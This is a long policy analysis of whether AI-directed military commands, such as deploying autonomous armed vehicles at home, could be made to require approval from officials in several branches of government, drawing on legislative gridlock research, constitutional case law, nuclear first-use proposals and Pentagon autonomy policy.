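Unity can make policy harder to change when a chamber decides by majority vote. Suppose it must decide two things, such as how many vehicles to send and how long they should stay. If every member prefers the current policy, no proposal can defeat it. But if the current policy is only the average of what members want, and three equal groups each want to move it in a different direction, any two groups can find a change they both prefer and outvote the third. Tsebelis found that unity makes change easier if the chamber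 needs a supermajority, because a proposal must then satisfy members whose views are further from the centre, and this is easier when members' views are closer together.

### Stalemate in Congress

American law-making is a good test of the theory because a bill normally needs approval from three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. In *Divided We Govern*, David Mayhew counted important laws and found about as many when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. This seems to contradict Tsebelis, because opposing parties should disagree more and so pass fewer laws. Tsebelis answers that most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the minority party can usually block a bill even when the other party controls Congress and the presidency.

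The political scientist Sarah Binder thought that counting laws was misleading without also counting the problems that needed them. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she used unsigned *New York Times* editorials to list the issues facing each two-year Congress from 1947 to 2012. She kept the issues that the newspaper had discussed at least four times, then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on them by the end of the term.

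The share of issues left unresolved rose over the period and reached 71% in 2011–12, about the same as in 1999–2000. Stalemate was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed, whichever parties controlled them. Both findings fit Tsebelis's theory. Divided government seemed to increase stalemate as well, but the estimate just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Much of this doubt comes from 2003–04, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency but 60% of issues went unresolved, compared with an average of 40% under one-party control.

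Congress did far better during the emergency of 2001–02, when it left only 34% of 35 major issues unresolved. Eight of those issues came directly from the September 11 attacks, and Congress and the president acted on all eight. They deadlocked on just under half of the rest. Congress authorized the use of force three days after the attacks, with only one vote against it across both chambers. This suggests that honest approvers will often agree quickly when an emergency is obvious. It also shows that a president may face little resistance after a frightening attack, when a bad command might pass as easily as a good one.

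Binder's measure has limits. Newspaper editors chose the issues, and some of the proposals that failed may have deserved to. She thinks 71% is probably too low because she counted weak compromises as successes. In 2012, for example, Congress renewed highway programmes for two years instead of the usual six or so, without settling how to pay for them later. Congress may also never have voted on an unresolved issue, so it is not equivalent to a refused request.

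*Legislating in polarized times* (2018) extends the series to 2016, but later evidence is more piecemeal. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion response to the pandemic two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, and the Senate vote was unanimous. But in autumn 2025, disagreement over spending closed much of the federal government for 43 days, longer than any earlier shutdown.

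### The record of supermajorities

A supermajority rule such as 8-of-12 gives no single institution a veto, but a minority of approvers can still block a command. Alexander Hamilton made the classic objection to this in *Federalist* No. 22, where he criticized the Articles of Confederation for requiring the votes of nine of the 13 states for major decisions. He argued that such rules "subject the sense of the greater number to that of the lesser", and that people who feel safe because a rule prevents bad actions forget how much good it can also prevent.

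Hamilton also warned that supermajorities help foreign governments. If making peace took two thirds of the votes, a country that wanted the war to continue would need to bribe only a little more than a third of the voters. An enemy might likewise bribe approvers to refuse a command. Comparisons of how hard it is to corrupt enough people to approve one don't cover this danger. Under a 10-of-12 rule, bribing any three people would stop a legitimate defence, while under the cross-branch rule the three would have to come from the same institution.

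Madison added another objection in *Federalist* 58. He accepted that requiring more than a majority might prevent some hasty laws, but thought a minority would use the rule to extract favours in emergencies, or would walk out to stop business altogether. In February 2011, 14 Wisconsin state senators walked out to block a budget bill. The Senate needed 20 of its 33 members present to pass it, and the majority party had only 19. The 14 stayed in Illinois for about three weeks, until the majority removed the bill's spending provisions and passed the rest in their absence.

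How often attempts to reach a supermajority succeed depends heavily on which cases are counted. By January 2025, American presidents had returned about 1,530 bills to Congress with a veto, and Congress had overridden 112 of them, or about 7%. An override takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. But presidents have little reason to veto a bill that already has that much support, so most of the vetoed bills were always unlikely to get two thirds.

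Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both chambers of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states, which ratified 27 of them, or 82%. Members of Congress have proposed more than 11,000, but most had little support and many repeated one another, so comparing the 27 with that total would overstate deadlock. The states ratified the amendment lowering the voting age to 18 in 100 days in 1971, but one on congressional pay, which Congress proposed in 1789, did not become law until 1992.

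### A prediction about the European Union

The European Union's enlargement in 2004 tested whether the mathematics of voting can predict deadlock. The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on laws, grew from 15 members to 25. Larger countries had more votes, and most laws needed a little over 70% of the votes to pass. From November 2004, these laws also needed the support of a majority of countries, and any government could ask for proof that the countries in favour had at least 62% of the EU's population.

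The economists Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén calculated a "passage probability" for these rules, the same measure as Coleman's power to act. With 15 members, about 8% of all possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a law. With 25 members, the figure fell below 4%, and they expected it to fall further as more countries joined. They warned that enlargement would make it much harder for the Council to act.

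That largely didn't happen. The political scientist Dimiter Toshkov reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found no large or lasting fall in the number of laws and no general slowdown that could be blamed on the new members. Most laws still passed without any government voting against them.

The prediction failed because governments don't vote at random. The European Commission, which drafts the laws, consults governments beforehand, and diplomats usually keep negotiating until they have enough support. The new members also shared many interests with the old ones. Some proposals must have been dropped before a vote, so the record overstates how often governments agreed. Still, halving the share of winning combinations clearly didn't halve the number of laws. The approval rates calculated for the twelve approvers may be wrong in the same way.

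Removing individual vetoes seems to have mattered more. Tsebelis points out that governments had long decided by unanimity in practice, even where the treaties allowed a qualified majority. This lasted until the 1980s, when they agreed to use majority votes for more laws. They then passed hundreds of laws, completing most of the single market within five years. Where unanimity is still required, one government can block the others. In December 2023, Viktor Orbán vetoed €50 billion in aid for Ukraine that the other 26 leaders supported, and held out for seven weeks.

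### Separate vetoes in Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 with a constitution that divided power between Greek Cypriots, about 77% of the population, and Turkish Cypriots, about 18%. The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on defence, security and foreign affairs. Parliament had 35 Greek Cypriot members and 15 Turkish Cypriot ones. Tax laws needed a majority of each group, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block them.

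The constitution called for an army of 2,000, with 60% of its soldiers from the larger community and 40% from the smaller, but it did not specify how to organize the units. The president, Archbishop Makarios, wanted soldiers from both communities to serve together throughout the army. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate units at the lower levels and vetoed the plan for mixed units in October 1961. Makarios then gave up on forming an army. In Tsebelis's terms, each preferred the status quo to the other's proposal.

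Turkish Cypriot members also blocked tax legislation in 1961, partly to press the government for the 30% of civil service jobs that the constitution had promised their community. Meanwhile, both communities built up secret armed groups. In November 1963, Makarios proposed 13 constitutional changes, including abolishing the vetoes and the separate majorities. Turkey rejected them, fighting broke out on 21 December, and the shared government collapsed.

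The vetoes helped prevent the army from forming, but they were not the only reason for the breakdown and may not have been the main one. Britain, Greece and Turkey had negotiated the settlement, and many Cypriots had never accepted it. Many Greek Cypriots still wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots wanted to partition the island. Without the vice-president's veto, Cyprus would probably have had an army sooner, but Turkish Cypriots might have seen that army as a threat.

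Makarios's attempt to remove the vetoes fits a wider pattern. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that governments were more likely to weaken or abolish institutions with strong veto powers, such as some upper houses, unless the same parties consistently dominated both the government and the institution. A cross-branch rule might therefore survive longest where the institutions already agree and the rule provides the least protection. A leader who can't remove the rule might build a force it doesn't cover, as both communities did in Cyprus.

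### From passing laws to approving commands

Most of this evidence comes from bodies that can bargain over the content of a decision and return to it later, while an approver of an AI command answers yes or no, often before a deadline. Some of these differences make deadlock more likely and others less likely.

Deadlock is more likely when approvers can't amend a request. In the example with 20 vehicles, suppose the president wants 60 and the legislature wants 30. If he asks for 50, the legislature refuses, even though both would rather have 35 than 20. If he correctly guesses its limit and asks for 39, it agrees, and he gets almost as much as it would allow. A president who knows the legislature's limit therefore benefits from a take-it-or-leave-it request, while one who guesses wrong does worse. Letting approvers attach limits, such as a maximum number of vehicles, would reduce both effects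 but take time.

Under a deadline, a late approval has the same effect as a refusal, so absences and vacancies are likely to cause a larger share of deadlocks than they do in law-making. Deadlines also leave little time to negotiate for approvers who hold out for something else, and Tuberville's kind of pressure depended on months of accumulating damage. But as Madison feared, a person whose signature is urgently needed can also demand more in return.

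Other differences should make deadlock rarer than in Congress. Any one of an institution's three approvers can sign for it, whereas a bill needs a majority of the House and usually 60 senators. The approvers' question is also narrower than those in most legislation, because they have to agree only on whether to send the force that night, not on a tax system or an immigration policy. Binder's results after September 11 suggest that agreement is easiest when nobody doubts there is an emergency. It would be harder if the only evidence were a classified report that a coup was about to begin.

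A 71% stalemate rate would therefore be a poor forecast for urgent commands, as would the near-perfect approval records of Germany's parliament and Britain's judicial commissioners. Honest disagreement may well be uncommon in clear emergencies. Absent officials and vacant posts are a more predictable problem, and a government can prepare for them more easily by appointing deputies and filling vacancies quickly.

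The harm a deadlock does depends on what happens in the meantime. Tsebelis points out that people who like the status quo benefit from rules that make it hard to change. While the FEC can't act, anyone who breaks campaign finance law benefits, and candidates who want to know what the law allows lose out. Inaction protects lawmakers when the proposed command is to surround parliament with automated vehicles, but it helps gunmen who have already seized the building.

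Once the machines are in the streets, deadlock would keep them there if withdrawal also required every institution's approval. A president who had deceived the other institutions into approving the deployment could keep his force around parliament by refusing to approve its withdrawal. Requiring fresh approval every few hours would make withdrawal the default, but then one institution's refusal, or a few absent approvers, could force the vehicles to pull back during a genuine attack.

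## Can legislators and judges lawfully approve executive commands?

American law would probably not allow the cross-branch rule in the form described so far. The Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped Congress from giving its own members a say over particular executive decisions, so a legislator's signature may be unlawful. An official inside the executive branch can lawfully sign but may lose his job for refusing, because the Court held in June 2026 that a president may dismiss officials who exercise executive power at will. Approval by judges is more likely to be lawful if they answer a legal question, as they do when they issue warrants. Parliamentary systems have fewer legal obstacles, but their legislators are often less independent of the government. No court is known to have ruled on an approval rule for AI commands, so these conclusions are inferences from other cases.

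### Legislators as approvers

The leading case concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya with a British passport who stayed in the United States after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge let him remain, using a power that Congress had given to the Attorney General. But the same law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people. Members voted without seeing the resolution, which had not been printed.

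In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House couldn't by itself overturn the Attorney General's decision to suspend a deportation. The House's vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so it was legislation, which both houses must approve and then send to the president to sign or veto. The Constitution lets one house act alone in only four cases, none of which covers military commands: the House brings impeachments, and the Senate tries them, confirms appointments and approves treaties.

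The House cancelled a decision after the executive had made it, whereas an approver must agree beforehand. This difference probably doesn't make the cross-branch rule lawful. Under a 1948 version of the immigration law, the Attorney General's decision took effect only if both houses voted for it, which is much closer to an approval rule. The Court described that version without ruling on it, but the same objection seems to apply, because the president had no chance to veto those votes either. A single legislator signing for Congress has an even weaker claim than both houses together.

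The ruling affected laws far beyond immigration. Justice Lewis Powell, who would have decided the case on narrower grounds, noted that Congress had put similar vetoes in hundreds of laws. One was the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which let the two houses order troops home without the president's signature. Most lawyers now consider that part invalid, so Congress has to pass a measure the president can veto. President Trump vetoed one about the war in Yemen in 2019 and another about Iran in 2020, and the Senate failed to override either veto.

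Congress also can't have an agent approve commands on its behalf. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a deficit-reduction law under which the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, calculated spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, and the Court held that it can't keep such a power over someone who carries out the law. Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, but the Court thought the possibility made him dependent on Congress.

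Another idea is for legislators to sign as private individuals. Congress tried this in 1986, when it leased two airports near Washington to a regional authority. Some members feared that the authority would move flights from National Airport, close to the Capitol, to distant Dulles. The law therefore required a review board of nine members of Congress, acting "in their individual capacities" on behalf of airport users. The board could veto the authority's budget, master plan and other major decisions.

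The Supreme Court struck down that veto in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), even though the board had let the disputed plan go ahead. If the veto was an executive power, members of Congress couldn't hold it, and if it was a legislative power, they had to use it by passing a law. The Court accepted that this board might be harmless but feared that Congress would copy it elsewhere. Congress then tried a weaker board, which a federal appeals court struck down in 1994. In 1993, the same court had objected even to two nonvoting congressional officials on the Federal Election Commission.

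Congress has weaker tools that the Court accepts. *Chadha* mentions laws that make the executive report a decision and wait before acting on it, and laws that give the executive a power for a limited time. A law might require the president to notify Congress two days before sending the vehicles, or to ask it every year to renew his authority to use them. The waiting period gives legislators time to object in public, but they would still need to pass a law to forbid the deployment, and he could veto it.

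Many committees also have an informal veto. Agencies often ask a committee for approval before moving money between programmes, because the same committee helps write their next budget. Louis Fisher, a specialist on Congress, counted more than 400 legislative vetoes in laws passed in the two decades after *Chadha*. But the threat of a smaller budget next year would do little to deter a president who is about to surround the legislature.

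Congress would also have to plan for losing in court. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the House's veto and left the Attorney General's power intact. If it treated an AI approval law the same way, the president could use the machines without approval. Under the airport law, if a court struck down the review board, the airport authority could no longer make any decision that the board could have vetoed. To prevent this, an AI law could similarly end the president's authority to use the machines if a court struck down the approval rule.

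### Judges as approvers, and as reviewers afterwards

American judges approve executive action every day when they sign search warrants. The judge decides whether particular facts meet a legal standard, and a defendant can usually challenge the search later.

The Supreme Court has also allowed judges to do some work outside their courts. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), a man sentenced for a cocaine offence challenged the Sentencing Commission's guidelines because at least three of its seven members had to be federal judges. The Court upheld the commission by eight votes to one. The judges served voluntarily and as individuals, and the work was similar to the sentencing they already did. But the Court warned the other branches not to borrow the judges' reputation to give political decisions "the neutral colors of judicial action".

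Deciding whether to send armed vehicles into the capital is much further from a judge's usual work than sentencing. A law might therefore have the judge decide only whether the facts meet a legal condition, such as gunmen holding the parliament, and let the other approvers decide whether to send the force. This seems closer to issuing a warrant, though not identical. In *Chadha*, the Court noted that federal judges have no "roving mandate" to correct executive agencies and can decide only actual legal disputes.

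Judges can be reluctant to rule on military commands, as the debate over drone strikes shows. In 2010, the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda cleric in Yemen, asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son. The judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought such military decisions belonged to the elected branches. A drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. Some senators later suggested a special court to review such strikes in advance, like the one that approves intelligence wiretaps, but Congress did not create it. Jeh Johnson, a former top lawyer at the Pentagon, warned in 2013 that such a court would hear only the government's side, in secret, and would probably approve nearly every request.

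A judge who approves a command may also have to rule on it later. Stepping aside could leave too few judges to decide the case. South Korea's Constitutional Court had eight sitting judges when it removed President Yoon in April 2025, and removing a president takes six votes. If three of those judges had approved his deployment of troops and then stepped aside, the other five couldn't have removed him even if they all agreed. A government could avoid this by choosing approvers from lower courts, although a higher court might still hesitate to condemn a command that a fellow judge had approved.

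The judge's signature could also protect the people who carried out an unlawful command. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use as evidence drugs that police had found under a defective warrant, because the officers had reasonably relied on a judge's approval. A president whose force had surrounded parliament could make a similar argument, which would be especially useful to him if he had deceived the judge.

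### The commander-in-chief argument

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. Presidents have often argued that Congress can decide whether the country has an army and whether it goes to war, but can't decide how the army fights. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress may pass any law essential to a war except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A legislator who can refuse a particular deployment seems to interfere in this way. *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026) explains that supporters of presidential control also argue that the president can act faster than Congress and is better at keeping operations secret.

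Supporters of congressional control over war point out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. The framers changed this to "declare" so that a president could respond to a sudden attack. Supporters see this as a narrow exception.

A Supreme Court case also supports their argument. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's navy secretary told captains to stop ships leaving those ports too. In 1799, Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as it left a French port. The Court made him pay damages in 1804 because the president's orders couldn't authorize a seizure that the law didn't allow.

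Lawyers usually approach such conflicts through *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, and Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the majority opinion.

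Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where his power may depend on events. His power is weakest when he defies a law, and his action is then lawful only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't restrict.

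If Congress required approval for certain AI commands, a president who gave such a command without approval would be in this weakest position. He would have to show that the decision was his alone to make. Jackson thought that a commander in chief has much less freedom at home than abroad, so the argument would be more persuasive for a strike on an enemy's missile launchers than for an order to surround the legislature. The Court has rarely accepted such claims in foreign affairs. It accepted one in 2015, when it upheld a president's refusal to follow a law on how passports describe Jerusalem, but that case concerned the president's power to recognize foreign states, not his command of the military.

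Congress could try attaching the approval rule to the money for the vehicles. It has cut off funds for military operations before, including combat in Indochina from August 1973 and most of the mission in Somalia after March 1994. Since Congress can also refuse to buy a weapon, it may seem odd that it can't buy one on condition that the president gets approval before using it.

The airport case is a good answer to this, because Congress could have kept both airports, but the Supreme Court still didn't let it hand them over on condition that its members had a veto. In 1996, the Justice Department made a similar argument about a bill to stop the president from spending money on American troops under United Nations commanders. It said Congress can't use its control of money to take over a decision that the Constitution gives to the president. A ban on using the vehicles inside the capital would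 therefore be easier to defend than a rule letting three particular legislators lift it.

Executive lawyers can also weaken a valid law by interpreting it narrowly. The War Powers Resolution generally limits "hostilities" without congressional approval to 60 days, with up to 30 more in some cases. Ravert describes how the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its operations in Libya weren't hostilities. In November 2025, the Trump administration said the same about strikes that had killed more than 60 people on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. The Justice Department had also argued that the Libya operation wasn't a war, partly because American personnel faced little risk, and the same reasoning might mean that no operation by a fully automated force counts as a war.

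Courts may not settle these disagreements. They often refuse to decide lawsuits that members of Congress bring over military action, as a federal appeals court did in 2000 after the bombing of Yugoslavia. The president's lawyers might then make the final decision about whether he needed approval.

### Consent to nuclear first use

The closest debate is about nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Reformers have long wanted to change this for first use, meaning a nuclear attack on an enemy that hasn't used nuclear weapons.

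Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 1984 that a president who starts a nuclear war takes over Congress's power to declare war. Because the whole Congress might be unable to decide in time, he proposed requiring the consent of a congressional committee. The obvious objection is that *Chadha*, decided a year earlier, struck down a veto by a single house, and a committee is smaller than a house. A defender could answer that the committee would be using Congress's own power over war, not supervising a power Congress had delegated to the executive. But Congress has always declared war through measures passed by both houses and signed by the president.

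A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would instead forbid the first use of nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. *Chadha* isn't a problem because the whole Congress decides. Opponents answer that the bill invades the president's command of the military and that a public debate would warn the enemy. They also worry about allies who count on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack overwhelms them. The 2017 version had another weakness, because it left the president to determine whether the enemy had already launched a nuclear strike, and a president could bypass Congress by claiming that it had.

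In *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed a faster check. Before a first strike, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Both officials work for the president, so the proposal avoids most of the legal problems. Its main weakness is that the president can replace officials who refuse. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused to fire the prosecutor investigating him. They were out of office within hours, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor.

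| Proposal | Who must agree | Does it cross branches? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, 1984 | A congressional committee | Yes | *Chadha* probably forbids it |
| Markey and Lieu, from 2016 | Both houses, by declaring war | Yes | Too slow and public in a crisis |
| Betts and Waxman, 2018 | Defence secretary and attorney general | No | The president can dismiss both |

Congress has enacted none of these. For AI commands, the Betts and Waxman approach could still stop an impulsive president, since replacing a cabinet member takes time and attracts attention. It would do less against a president who had planned a coup and appointed both officials with that in mind.

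### Approvers the president can dismiss

One improvement would be to give the decision to an independent panel inside the executive branch, whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct. For 90 years, Congress had some reason to think this was lawful, because in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer and competition regulator.

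The Supreme Court changed that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter. The law let him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the sole reason he gave was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled for him six to three and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who can't answer to voters for officials he can't dismiss. The dissenters pointed out that the Constitution has no general rule on dismissals.

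The case was about a regulator, but an official who authorizes a military deployment seems even more clearly to exercise executive power. The Court left room for exceptions, and on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled against the president's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow and about her chance to answer the accusations against her. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A panel that approves AI commands would have no such history.

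*Slaughter* also affects approvers who come from other branches. In the 1790s, the Chief Justice sat on a board that checked the quality of coins and, with the vice-president, on a commission that bought back government debt. The Supreme Court said that the president could remove them from these bodies but not from their main jobs. The president might likewise be able to remove a judge from an AI approval panel, but not from her court. Such panels can also deadlock. In March 1792, the debt commission split evenly over buying debt during a financial panic while the Chief Justice, John Jay, was away, so its members had to write to him for his opinion.

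Military officers have limited protection. In peacetime, a president generally can't dismiss an officer from the service without a court martial, but can remove the officer from a particular post. Trump removed Charles Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 2025. An officer who refused to sign could therefore keep their rank but lose their role as an approver.

However, a president who fires someone for refusing to sign still needs a replacement who will, and Congress has more control over replacements than over firings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote. If the law also allowed only Senate-confirmed members to approve AI commands, with no temporary substitutes, a president who fired the whole panel couldn't issue those commands until the Senate confirmed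 new members. The law would also have to require several signatures, since otherwise the president could fire everyone except one compliant member. But a hostile Senate could cause deadlock by confirming nobody.

### Parliamentary systems

Parliamentary systems don't separate the legislature and executive so sharply. British ministers normally sit in Parliament, and Parliament could pass a law requiring certain commands to have approval from a committee of its members. No rule like the one in *Chadha* would stop it. But the government usually controls a majority in Parliament. That majority could repeal the law, and its members' approval would add little to a minister's.

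Judges in these systems can face limits similar to those in *Mistretta*. Australia's High Court held in 1995 that judges could approve telephone taps if they agreed to do so as individuals. A year later, it ruled that a judge couldn't write a report for a minister on whether to protect an Aboriginal heritage site, because the task tied her too closely to the government. Approving a minister's military command might well raise the same objection.

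A constitution can also give a small group of legislators power in an emergency, much as Stone wanted. Germany's has a Joint Committee of 48 people, two thirds from the Bundestag and one third from the chamber that represents the states. It can replace the full parliament if the country is under attack and the Bundestag can't meet in time, though Germany has never used this procedure. The parties fill the Bundestag's places in proportion to their strength, and government ministers can't hold them. The committee needs two thirds of the votes cast to decide that the country is under attack, so a government with a narrow majority would usually need some opposition votes. Hungary's governing alliance could often have reached two thirds alone.

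## Which government AI commands could carry the requirement, and how would it be built?

A cross-branch rule would work best for commands that are rare and dangerous and can wait at least a few hours, such as letting an armed autonomous force operate inside the country. It would work badly for individual strikes in a war, because there are too many of them and some can't wait even a minute. The Pentagon already requires several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, but they all work in one department, and they approve the weapon rather than the orders it later receives.

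### Six approvals from one department

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The same officials must approve it again before the armed forces start using it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

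That makes six approvals from four people, three civilians and one general or admiral. All four work under the defence secretary, and the president can remove any of them from their posts. The directive only slightly resembles a cross-branch rule, in that it requires approval from both the civilian executive and the military.

The deputy defence secretary alone can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need and any of the four asks. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Notification lets legislators object to a waiver but not stop it.

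The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or unarmed machines, and it exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles from attack. It also requires no new approval when a commander uses a weapon within the mission that the officials approved. If they had approved the vehicles in the example for guarding buildings in cities, an order to surround the parliament might not need another signature. But a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. A cross-branch rule would need a similar provision, since a software update can greatly change how an approved machine behaves.

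### The rewrite, the defence bill and the new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the new version would protect civilians and allied troops from mistakes. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Forethought points out that the government could rescind the directive at any time.

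The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would write the existing review into law. If the bill becomes law, a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review alone, but the approvals would still come from inside the secretary's own department.

The bill's future is uncertain. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress was still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which gives Congress more reason to demand a say over military AI,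 and the president more reason to veto a bill that grants it.

Hegseth wants to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the headquarters partly working by 1 October 2027. She writes that creating the command requires a law, but according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it himself and tell Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill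 as weak. According to the Pentagon's memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A single headquarters might make this harder to ensure, depending largely on whether its commander would direct the machines in operations or mainly buy them and train units for other commanders.

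The administration has a different idea of accountability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum describes a single chain of command, from the voters through the president they elected to the soldiers. Someone who holds this view could object that if four institutions share a decision, voters can't tell whom to blame for a bad one. This is a real drawback, and for a war abroad it may be a good reason to leave most decisions with the president. It is a much weaker reason when the command is to surround parliament, because doing so could take away the voters' means of removing him.

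### What reformers have proposed

Forethought's policy post suggests several ways to make it harder to use autonomous weapons against domestic opponents. They include limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several parties to authorize its use, and geofencing, which is software that stops the weapons from operating in certain places. The post doesn't specify who the parties would be, how many would have to agree, or whether a court could veto an order. The choice of parties matters a great deal, because three ministers could meet the requirement without approval from another branch of government.

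A court veto would also work differently from a required court signature. With a veto, the vehicles can move unless a judge objects in time, so an absent judge can't hold up a rescue, but a judge who learns of a coup an hour late can't stop it. If the vehicles need a judge's signature to move, an absent judge can hold up a rescue, but the vehicles can't be used in a coup unless a judge signs.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress forbid the use of AI in certain sensitive government functions unless Congress has approved the particular system. These functions might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. A president who wanted to use AI for one of them would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to operate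 it. The two sides would negotiate changes, and Congress would then approve the system by passing an ordinary law. Development and testing would not need separate approval, nor would narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace many officials. Anyone who knowingly broke the ban, including a company that helped, could face civil and criminal penalties.

Because both houses vote and the president signs, O'Keefe's plan avoids the constitutional problem with a legislator's signature. A president would also find it harder to corrupt a majority of each house than one of three legislators. The plan approves systems, though, not individual commands. Congress could partly make up for this by specifying in each law who may give orders and for what purpose, and by cancelling the approval if anyone breaks those conditions. But cancelling a legal approval doesn't stop a vehicle whose software never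 checks for one. The penalties would also be weakest against the president's own orders, since federal prosecutors work for him and he can pardon federal crimes.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June 2026, comes closer to requiring approval for individual commands, because a senior official would have to approve high-consequence actions. This could stop an AI system or a junior officer from taking such an action alone, but it would do little to restrain a president who had appointed the official.

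### Could Congress approve anything in time?

O'Keefe accepts that giving a gridlocked Congress more to decide could deprive the government of useful technology. He mainly answers that the alternative is worse, because he finds it hard to imagine an automated executive branch turning out well without much stronger oversight. He adds that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. To help today's Congress judge AI systems, he would create an office of technical experts, with separate staffs for the majority and minority parties and some shared staff.

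Such an office would help with a lack of expertise, but Congress often deadlocks for other reasons. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill, and their leader cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's total cost. That would also have delayed approval of any AI system in the bill, even one that nobody had objected to.

Delay in approving an AI system often does little harm. If Congress doesn't approve one for prosecuting crimes, human prosecutors can carry on as before, as long as the government still employs them. Once an agency has replaced most of its staff with AI, letting an approval expire would nearly close the agency, so Congress would feel great pressure to renew the approval. Congress would therefore have the most power over the first deployment. It could keep more of that power afterward by requiring agencies to retain enough people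 to do the work without AI.

### Which commands can wait for four signatures?

Approvers need time to read what they sign. If a commander requested 1,000 strikes a day and a judge spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 167 hours a day. Three judges working eight-hour shifts would have 24 hours in total, or less than a minute and a half per strike.

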